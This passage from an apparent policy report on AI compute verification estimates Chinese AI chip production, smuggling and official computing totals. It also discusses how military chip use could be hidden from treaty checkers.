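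Here the Army may receive money rather than spend it. The developer or its tenant would buy the chips and hold the invoices, and the Army would hold the lease and collect rent. A search of the Army's budget might therefore find no large computing purchase, even with 100,000 chips on the site. The tenant's revenue would include any computing it sold to the Army, but if the Army accepted computing time in place of rent, there might be no ordinary sale for either side to record.

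The public can see the solicitation and perhaps, later, the winning developer's name. Finding out who uses the computers may be much harder. Some data centres on military bases could end up serving only civilian customers, so their location doesn't establish that the chips are for military use.

### When one building serves civilian and military customers

China already has a version of this mixed use. WireScreen reports that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force gave Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract (about $2.8 million) for GPU time. The chips stay in an ordinary data centre and the military sends its jobs to them. At the same assumed $3 per chip-hour, the contract would cover about 107 chips for a year. McFaul and Bresnick found a similar July 2024 request from a PLA unit for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could also provide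 Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

Classified cloud contracts make it easy to count chips twice or to miss them. Suppose a building holds 50,000 chips, of which 30,000 serve civilian customers and 20,000 serve an army. If the reporting rules have the cloud company declare every chip it owns and the army declare every chip it uses, a checker who adds the declarations gets 70,000, which is 40 percent too high. If the rules instead let the company leave out the military chips because they are secret, and let the army leave them out because it doesn't own them, the total is 30,000, which is 40 percent too low.

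Spending can be double-counted in the same way. If an agency pays a contractor $100 million, and the contractor passes $80 million to a cloud company that spends $50 million on chips, the three contracts add up to $230 million, even though only $50 million was spent on hardware.

The remedy is to have the legal owner declare each chip once, by serial number, and to record its users separately. This works for chip counts, provided that secrecy doesn't excuse the owner from declaring. To divide the use of a chip that runs civilian jobs in the morning and military ones at night, the checker also needs chip-hours.

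### Why contracts give a minimum

The public contracts can't be scaled up to a reliable total, because the share of spending they cover is unknown. The two-year total would be about $5.4 billion if the notices that McFaul and colleagues read covered a tenth of the PLA's spending on AI, and about $54 billion if they covered a hundredth. Reading more public notices won't show which figure is closer, because the secret contracts never enter the sample. McFaul and colleagues say that the dataset may not be representative.

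Contracts are more useful for finding omissions in a specific declaration. Suppose a state declares that one of its laboratories has no H100s, but a checker finds a contract award notice for sixteen. The state then has to produce the chips or show that the order fell through. If the checker finds no notice, the declaration is hardly more credible than before.

An award notice also names the seller, so a checker knows whose books to request. WireScreen mapped 374 firms that supplied or bid for this kind of work in China. They range from listed companies with decades of history to single-employee shell companies that exist to bid for one buyer's contracts. The shell companies' books may be of little use.

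## Estimating chip supply when chips are made at home or smuggled

Asking sellers for their records works best when the sellers are few and outside the buyer's country, as they are in most of the AI chip market. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use. A government that buys from this supply chain leaves records it doesn't control.

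Those records can support precise counts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese imports of Nvidia's H20 at about 220,000 H100e, worth almost $18 billion. Epoch AI can estimate Nvidia's official sales to China because Nvidia discloses information about its revenue there. CoreWeave's computing capacity is even easier to estimate because the company has published its chip counts and power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of about 3 percent either way.

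A state whose own companies make chips doesn't need to buy them abroad. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, to make them. Neither company publishes how many are made, so outsiders have to estimate how many the factories could have produced.

### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. Some dies turn out faulty. A packaging plant mounts the good ones next to their memory, with two dies in each of Huawei's current chips. The estimate is therefore:

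chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

The number of wafers available for Ascend dies depends on how SMIC divides its production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Ascend dies compete for this capacity with phone processors and with AI chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. In SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario, Ascend takes at most 20,000 wafers a month, but the firm says a single-digit percentage of capacity would be enough for more than a million dies.

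A checker who knows a chip's design can work out the number of dies per wafer mostly from geometry. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a detailed Epoch AI report that gives the die sizes. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones.

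Yield, the share of dies that work, is the hardest input to pin down. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of Huawei's small phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same formula, yield would be about 35 percent for the Ascend 950's dies and 18 percent for the 910C's. One wafer would then supply 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, so a checker who counts the wafers correctly but assumes the wrong design could misestimate the number of chips by more than a factor of three.

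According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, only 20 percent of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon meet their specification. The calculation below uses that figure as the low die yield and assumes 50 percent as the high one. Of the two packaging yields, one is above and the other below the 80 percent that Epoch AI uses for Huawei's earlier chips.

| Input for the Ascend 950 | Low | High |
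|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 140 | 140 |
| Die yield | 20% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 90% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 |
| **Chips per year** | **590,000** | **7.6 million** |
| **H100e per year, at 0.5 each** | **290,000** | **3.8 million** |

No input differs by more than a factor of four, but the results differ by a factor of 13. A checker can't assume the errors will cancel, because a manufacturer that is getting better at a process tends to run more wafers and lose fewer dies at the same time. Both changes raise output, so an old estimate will tend to be too low.

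Estimates based on wafer counts also need to allow for production time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If the number of wafers doubles every year, an eight-month delay makes finished output about 37 percent lower than the current wafer count suggests.

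### The limit set by memory

Memory supply offers a second way to count Ascend chips, which are of little use without memory. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. An Ascend 910C needs eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so dividing the supply of stacks by eight gives the largest number of 910Cs that Huawei can finish, however many processor dies it has.

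In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that memory, not SMIC, had become the bottleneck. They expected China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese memory would support about 240,000 chips of a different type, the Ascend 950DT. The 950DT uses four larger stacks instead of the 910C's eight, so Epoch AI's figure implies only about a million stacks, about half as many as Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI's estimate is also very sensitive to timing. Allowing for CXMT's growth during the year and a five-month production delay cut the 2026 result by three quarters.

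Even so, the memory limit is much more informative than the wafer calculation. It is well below the lowest result in the table, so as long as it applies, a checker hardly needs to know SMIC's yield.

Huawei has exceeded the limit partly by drawing on stockpiles. Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million foreign HBM stacks when American export controls on them took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of these to direct sales by Samsung, including seven million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company for roughly $500 million. An estimate of Huawei's output in 2024 or 2025 based only on SMIC's wafers would have left out these dies, although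 a teardown of a finished 910C revealed TSMC dies and Korean memory.

Estimating what remains of a stockpile means subtracting one uncertain number from another. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It then deducts about 7.6 million for chips Huawei had already made, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder would be enough for 410,000 if Huawei's share were 90 percent, but only 150,000 if it were 70 percent. Changing Huawei's assumed share by ten percentage points therefore changes the estimate by 130,000 chips, which is more than the example cluster contains.

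Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. By early 2026, it had started mass-producing the 950PR, another version of its new chip. Epoch AI thinks this version uses slower, more plentiful memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Slower memory is suitable for processing a user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory in 2025 and judged it unsuitable for leading models. A year later, a checker who treated HBM as a fixed limit on production would have missed about 750,000 chips.

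### Why estimates of Huawei's output disagree

Jeffrey Kessler, then the US Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later Patel and colleagues put the number at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

Foreign stocks may explain part of the difference, if Kessler meant only chips whose dies and memory came from China. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, though Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. If they are right about SMIC, foreign stocks can't explain the whole difference. An official who assumed much lower yields would get a much lower total. Officials who run export controls may also be inclined to believe figures that show the controls working, although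 that is a guess.

How a chip is defined complicates estimates for 2026 as much as the evidence does. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, or about three million dies, and it cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship that many chips.

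| Estimate | Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascend chips, including those with foreign parts |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished Ascend chips, including those with foreign parts |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support |
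| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, two to a chip |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascend chips, including 750,000 without HBM |

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on memory supply. It counted 750,000 chips with the slower memory, 430,000 910Cs that use foreign memory from earlier years, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. It estimated the smuggling from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Asian distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative. Its figures for CXMT's production capacity come from SemiAnalysis, so the close agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

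The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e and a 950 as about 0.5, so the total depends on the mix of models as well as the number of chips. Cambricon's 2026 target of 500,000 chips would add to this total if SMIC can deliver them.

A 100,000-H100e military cluster would take about 11 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. Nobody outside China can measure that output to within 11 percent, so a diversion of this size wouldn't show in the total.

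### Chips that smugglers bring in

Foreign sellers have records of the chips that are later smuggled, but those records list the wrong buyer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in violation of American export controls through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

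The study reaches this figure in two ways. One starts outside China, with indictments and press reports of chips that went missing from legitimate trade. The alleged cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Half of that total comes from a US indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of those servers to China.

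Another large case of record reconciliation involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap doesn't show where the missing chips went, and the study's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

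Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from known cases by guessing what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). This guess affects the total more than any of the case evidence does. Before any discount for false allegations, the 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 at 80 percent detection and 2.8 million at 10 percent. After discounts for doubtful cases, the median estimate from this approach is 530,000.

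The other approach starts from reporters' interviews with sellers in China's grey market. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds a small amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, the study assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so wide, the resulting estimate of 700,000 H100e has a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

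Epoch AI then averages the simulated results of the two approaches, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but some of that narrowing may be unjustified because five cases appear in the evidence for both approaches. Epoch AI also can't tell how far the chips in the Supermicro indictment overlap with those the Financial Times found on sale in China. The low end of 290,000 in particular looks a little too high.

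ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The difference is smaller in physical chips (378,000 against 466,000) because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips are Nvidia's newer, faster models.

As a different kind of check, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares Taiwan's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Taiwan. For servers, the Chinese figure is 75 times higher. Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

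Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026, which would buy roughly 240,000 to 310,000 H100e at $35,000 to $45,000 each. They call the public statistics "infallible", but this overstates their reliability, since the customs category also includes ordinary servers and some mismatch between countries' figures is normal. The method works without the buyer's cooperation as long as China keeps publishing its import figures.

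They also say their wider data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.3 million H100e if the figure means the power of whole computer systems and the chips are mostly recent. The figure may include most of 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025.

### Testing the bound of a million unexplained chips

Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owner. They judged that further work could explain all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. These figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's five million H100e are about a quarter of the world total, which matches the 20.2 million figure only if it is also in H100e. A million H100e could be about 400,000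 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips or two million Ascend 950s.

The traced chips seem to belong to only seven companies. Five American technology companies hold about 14.3 million H100e, CoreWeave about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000, for a total of 15.7 million. Many of the untraced chips must therefore have ordinary owners that Epoch AI hasn't listed. Epoch AI mentions smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own computers, national laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects. Governments promote these projects, but companies mostly own them, and they provided about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that further research could trace many of these chips.

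Smuggled chips are harder to fit within their bound of one million. Epoch AI assumes that these chips came from the stock of smaller cloud companies and server assemblers, so the 3.36 million H100e in the "other" category already includes them. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would take up two-thirds of the bound, and the top of the range, 1.6 million, would exceed it even without any other unknown owners.

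Domestic production adds to the problem. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips, along with the chips China bought legally, to Chinese customers as a group, and doesn't divide this 1.12 million H100e among owners. If further work traced half of it, the other 560,000 and the median estimate for smuggled chips would still total 1.22 million H100e in China with no identified owner.

The subtraction also misses chips that were never in the total. The 20.2 million is a sum of estimated sales, so if a state made chips and delivered them directly to its army, and analysts underestimated the factory's output, the uncounted chips would be in neither the total nor the remainder. This error could be large. Estimates for Huawei in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, a gap of as much as 480,000 H100e, or nearly half the bound.

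It also weakens over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, which would more than double the world's stock. If the unexplained share stayed at about 5 percent, it would exceed two million H100e by the end of the year. Huawei's estimated 2026 output and the trade that Nanos and colleagues describe would add over a million in China alone.

However, Koopmanschap and Barten offered the figure of a million unexplained chips as an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and those chips are unlikely to be all in one place. Smugglers sell to many buyers, and one seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Most of China's untraced chips are surely in the data centres of its large technology companies. A million may well be a generous limit for one hidden cluster at the end of 2025, but it is too low to be a safe limit for all the chips without a known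 owner, from which a secret project would draw.

### Secure Enclave and American defence chips

The United States is also paying for a domestic supply of chips for its armed forces. In September 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to expand the trusted manufacture of advanced chips for the government. In August 2025 the government, already a funder and customer of Intel, agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company and counted $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money towards the price.

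A foreign checker would face some of the same difficulties with Intel as with Huawei. Intel publishes audited accounts, but it doesn't have to disclose in them how many wafers it processes for defence customers or what is on those wafers. Even a fairly small production line could matter. A line processing 500 wafers a month, with 65 large dies on each wafer and half of them working, could supply about 195,000 H100-sized dies a year.

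This calculation estimates capacity, and the programme may not include AI chips at all, because its stated purpose is to supply secure chips for government use in general. The Pentagon can get AI compute more easily by buying or renting Nvidia's chips. If it did have its own chips made, it would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so 195,000 similar chips would require almost a million stacks. Micron is the only American company among the three established suppliers, and its sales records would be the best place for a checker to look, if Washington allowed it.

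### Whether a few visible factories are enough

Supporters of chip tracking can reply that all of these estimates start from a handful of very large factories. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is now too large and complex to build in secret. They add that any future covert fab would be easier to find than the data centres its chips went to. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this concentration of production to track new chips from the factory onwards.

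The argument is convincing about hidden factories but less helpful for counting what a known factory makes. Outsiders know about SMIC's and CXMT's plants, but the wafer calculation's highest estimate was still 13 times its lowest, mainly because outsiders don't know how SMIC divides its capacity or how many dies fail. Inspectors inside the plants could remove most of that uncertainty by counting wafers and finished chips directly. They would need China's consent, or America's in the case of Intel.

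Even the best-known factories can make chips for a hidden buyer. TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for a customer that turned out to be a front for Huawei, although it is the most closely watched chip manufacturer in the world and has no interest in helping Huawei evade American law.

Some bottlenecks in the supply chain are also easing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, but SMIC makes Ascend dies with older machines. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

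High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Chinese chip production for now, but SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM. Its rough, optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 are also uncertain. With strict enforcement of American export controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms if China's chip production grew slowly, and five times as much if it grew quickly.

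## Official statistics and independent maps of state-directed computing networks

China's government publishes a running total of the AI computing power installed in the country, which factory estimates can't provide. The total was 2,592 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) at the end of September 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). One exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second, roughly what a thousand H100s can do at 16-bit precision. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 100 EFLOPS, or 4 percent of the national total.

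A foreign verifier can read this number without asking Beijing for anything. Finding out which machines it includes is much harder, partly because so many organisations own them.

### Who plans, owns and pays for the network

The Chinese government began planning "East Data, West Computing" in 2020 and officially launched it in 2022. The programme aims to shift computing from the crowded east coast to inland regions with cheap land and electricity. Planners chose eight hub regions. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing are close to customers. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia take work that can tolerate delay.

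The national integrated computing network is meant to connect these hubs, so that a customer in one province can use idle machines in another. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American policy group SCSP, describes 2023 guidelines under which builders were to put 60 percent of new capacity in the hubs. The guidelines required "rigid implementation", which Strider and SCSP take as a hint that builders hadn't been following the plan.

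In the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), its internet regulator and other central government bodies set a target of 300 EFLOPS of total computing capacity by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI.

Ownership is much less centralised. Strider and SCSP identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers of Chinese AI data centres. Of these, 228 were companies, 77 were government bodies (mostly local) and 13 were universities or research institutes. The companies include the three state-owned telecoms operators and private firms such as Alibaba. One centre in Chengdu, which cost about $1.5 billion, belongs to a venture between two state-owned companies and Huawei. It advertises "smart military" services alongside civilian ones.

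Companies also pay for much of the construction. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia and invested a combined total of more than 200 billion yuan. Local governments subsidise customers. Shanghai covers 20 percent of contract costs for companies developing core algorithms and models, and Hangzhou gives small and medium-sized firms 50 million yuan a year (about $6.8 million) to buy computing.

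The state promotes the exchange of computing capacity but mostly leaves sales to the market. Its plan for connecting the country's computing, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes this approach as market-led and government-promoted. A national platform is gradually linking up with provincial ones, and its marketplace has more than 200 service providers and 10,000 business users. CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, reports in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that sellers usually price large training runs by the server-month and smaller jobs by the chip-hour.

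Some of these markets are still very small. Wuxi's city platform had pooled about 3.6 EFLOPS from 20 centres, equal to around 3,600 H100s, but had sold only 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would pay for about 130 H100s for a year. The centres can presumably also sell directly to customers.

The network creates records that would be useful to a checker. The action plan calls for platforms to collect standard identifiers for "public" computing resources, and MIIT announced in September 2026 that it could now monitor computing power nationwide. Beijing may therefore hold something close to a national register of AI data centres. A foreign inspector would need Beijing's consent to read it, and it may well omit an army data centre that sells nothing to the public.

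### The official totals

The published totals come from three official bodies. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) reports the end-2025 figure from the National Data Administration. *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) gives the March 2026 figure, and *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) gives the June figure and the 2030 target.

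| Date | AI computing, EFLOPS | Official body |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | CAICT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT |

The series has an odd jump in the last quarter of 2025. MIIT said the September 2026 figure was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total must then have risen by roughly 536 EFLOPS by the end of December, equivalent to about 540,000 H100s and more than in any of the next three quarters. Construction may have surged, but the December figure comes from a different agency, so part of the jump could be a change in what officials counted.

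Different counting methods miss different chips. In its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), the think tank CAICT estimated the world's AI computing power by multiplying each year's chip shipments by the average performance of that year's chips, then adding up six years of results. If officials still estimate China's total this way, it could include chips in a warehouse or on an army base, since the method needs only sales data. If they now add up reports from data centres, the total would leave out the chips of any owner who doesn't report.

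The regional figures are also hard to reconcile with the national one. CAICT reports that the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, 80.8 percent of it for AI. That is about 174 EFLOPS, or only 22 percent of the national AI total for June, which would be strange for a programme meant to put most new capacity in the hubs. Shanghai alone reported 100 EFLOPS of AI computing in July. The hub figure may cover only specially designated zones, or it may use a different number format.

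Outside estimates give some support to the official national total of 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.59 million H100e. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million H100e to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, for which its median estimate was 660,000. The sum, 1.78 million H100e, is about 12 percent above the official total, even though the two figures come from very different methods.

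This makes it unlikely that the official figure is far off, but it doesn't help much in finding a hidden cluster. The two totals differ by 190,000 H100e, nearly twice the size of the example cluster. The outside total could also be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million, depending on where the true number of smuggled chips falls in Epoch AI's range.

### Why exaFLOPS don't convert neatly into chips

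To compare the official total with sales records, a checker has to convert it into a number of chips. That number depends mainly on which chips the data centres use, and the total isn't broken down by chip type.

Suppose first that all 2,592 EFLOPS came from chips like the H100. There would be about 2.6 million of them.

Now suppose the chips were like the average one sold in China in 2024. 谷, summarising a report by the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, gives China's AI computing that year as 725.3 EFLOPS, up 74.1 percent. So the country added about 309 EFLOPS. CAICT, also citing IDC, says suppliers shipped more than 2.7 million AI chips there that year. If no chips were retired, each new one added about 114 trillion operations a second, roughly a ninth of an H100. At that speed, the same 2,592 EFLOPS would require about 23 million chips.

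The second answer is surely too high for 2026, because newer chips are faster. Even so, a ninefold range is far too wide for reconciliation. An inspector who found five million chips in the sales records could not tell from the official total whether that was too many or too few.

Pilz and colleagues found that many Chinese computing figures also don't specify a number format, although a news report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) specifies that the June 2026 figure is in 16-bit format. CAICT's 2021 white paper converted AI computing to 32-bit format before adding it to other kinds. Strider and SCSP assume that doubling a 32-bit figure gives its 16-bit equivalent. That is right for one 32-bit mode of the H100, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the chip is about 15 times slower than it is at 16 bits.

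The choice of multiplier can change whether China appears to have met its 2025 target for AI computing. The target was 105 EFLOPS, which Strider and SCSP treat as a 32-bit figure. With a multiplier of two, the target was 210 EFLOPS at 16 bits, and China had almost four times that capacity by June 2025. With a multiplier of 15, the target was about 1,550 EFLOPS, and China had reached only about half of it.

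Some published figures also combine planned and installed capacity. CAICT reports more than 62 EFLOPS "built and under construction" for Shenzhen but describes Beijing's 33 EFLOPS as a cumulative total, so adding the two would count some chips that had not yet been bought.

### The map of 207 data centres

Strider and SCSP's map of individual sites is the most detailed public check on the totals. Their researchers searched open sources for facilities that Chinese organisations own and that Chinese-language sources call an "intelligent computing centre" or "supercomputing centre". They counted only those that the owner had announced before March 2025 and that, according to authoritative Chinese sources, served AI work such as machine learning. They found 207 facilities, 106 operating and 101 only announced.

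The sites with a known capacity add up to more than 750 EFLOPS, which is close to the official 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 mostly by coincidence. About 395 EFLOPS of the map's total came from centres that weren't operating yet. The other 350 or so came from operating centres, and even for these Strider and SCSP used the maximum planned capacity if a project had several phases. They expected many of the unfinished sites to take another five to ten years to reach full size.

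So the operating centres on the map account for at most 44 percent of the official total, assuming both use 16-bit figures. The map leaves out data centres that aren't called intelligent computing centres, even if a cloud company has put thousands of AI chips in them, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily secret. Some of the mapped centres also had no published capacity. The report gives the number with a known capacity as 184 in one place, 170 in another, and 168 in its breakdown by status.

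The map is closer to official sources on the number of sites. An analyst at an institute affiliated with MIIT said that China had finished or started more than 250 AI computing centres by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP found about four-fifths as many using public sources, though the definitions may differ.

Most of these sites are small. The operating centres with a known capacity average about 3.7 EFLOPS, equivalent to 3,700 H100s. A 100,000-H100 cluster would be 27 times that size, so it would stand out on the map if its owner announced it.

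Strider and SCSP also screened 856 organisations (the 318 stakeholders and their parent companies, with some overlap) for military links. They found 88 with ties to the military, the defence industry or entities under American restrictions. A tie can be as slight as registration as a PLA supplier. It gives a checker a reason to ask about a data centre's customers, but it doesn't establish that any of the centre's chips are used for military work.

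### Project documents from Xinjiang

Government approvals can show what a developer plans to put inside a building. In 2025 Bloomberg reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings from Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. They found plans for 39 data centres that together would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from China. Most of the chips would go to one compound in Xinjiang.

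That would be about 115 EFLOPS, more than the example cluster. But an approval, like a tender notice, doesn't prove delivery, and the developers didn't explain how they would get the chips. American officials told Bloomberg they believed there were only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in the country. Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate is much higher, so the officials may have been wrong, but a higher national total wouldn't show that the chips went to these particular buildings.

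For *Hardwired Repression*, a C4ADS study, Kondi (2026) reviewed a much larger collection of about 420,000 projects that Xinjiang's local authorities and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps had approved, and picked out those that mentioned data centres. The Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies, owned and operated several of the region's data centres as of 2025. Xinjiang isn't one of the eight official hubs, but Kondi says local officials often use the national programme to justify their own projects.

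Kondi's documents are useful for identifying owners and hardware. One contract, for a surveillance system at a vocational school, lists individual graphics cards and 15 facial-recognition devices. These cards are far less powerful than an H100 and legal to export to China. Kondi warns readers not to extrapolate from her case studies, so her work can't provide a total for Xinjiang, let alone for China.

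### Idle machines and unlisted supercomputers

Chinese officials have reasons both to exaggerate their computing power and to hide it. Idle capacity is the clearest sign of exaggeration, or at least of overbuilding. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a much better official figure, a utilisation rate of 71.4 percent for computing facilities nationwide.

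The two figures may not contradict each other. They are more than a year apart, one covers only new facilities, and the official rate seems to include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. "Utilisation" could also mean that a customer has rented a server, that the server is switched on, or that its chips are busy. CAICT reports that even well-run AI clusters typically reach only 40 to 50 percent of their chips' theoretical speed during training.

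CAICT admits that use is very uneven and that the centres led by local governments and state investment companies have the most room to improve. It also mentions a tendency to put construction ahead of operation. CAICT works for the ministry that promotes these centres, so its criticism is more persuasive than its praise would be.

Idle capacity makes a checker's work harder, because an operator could claim that a rack without customer records was idle when the army was using it. If the 71.4 percent rate applied to AI computing, about 625 EFLOPS, equal to 625,000 H100s, would have been unused in June 2026. Electricity data could help distinguish idle racks from those in military use, if somebody meters the racks separately.

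Supercomputers are the best-known case of concealment. Chinese machines used to lead the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Around 2021, after the United States had restricted several Chinese supercomputing organisations, China's centres stopped submitting their fastest new systems, probably to avoid further sanctions.

Outsiders learned about the machines anyway, largely because scientists published work they had done on them. In 2021 Yong Liu and colleagues won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine that wasn't on the list. Their paper described a run on nearly 42 million processor cores at 1.2 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 EFLOPS in a mix of formats. An expert could work out much of the machine's design from those details.

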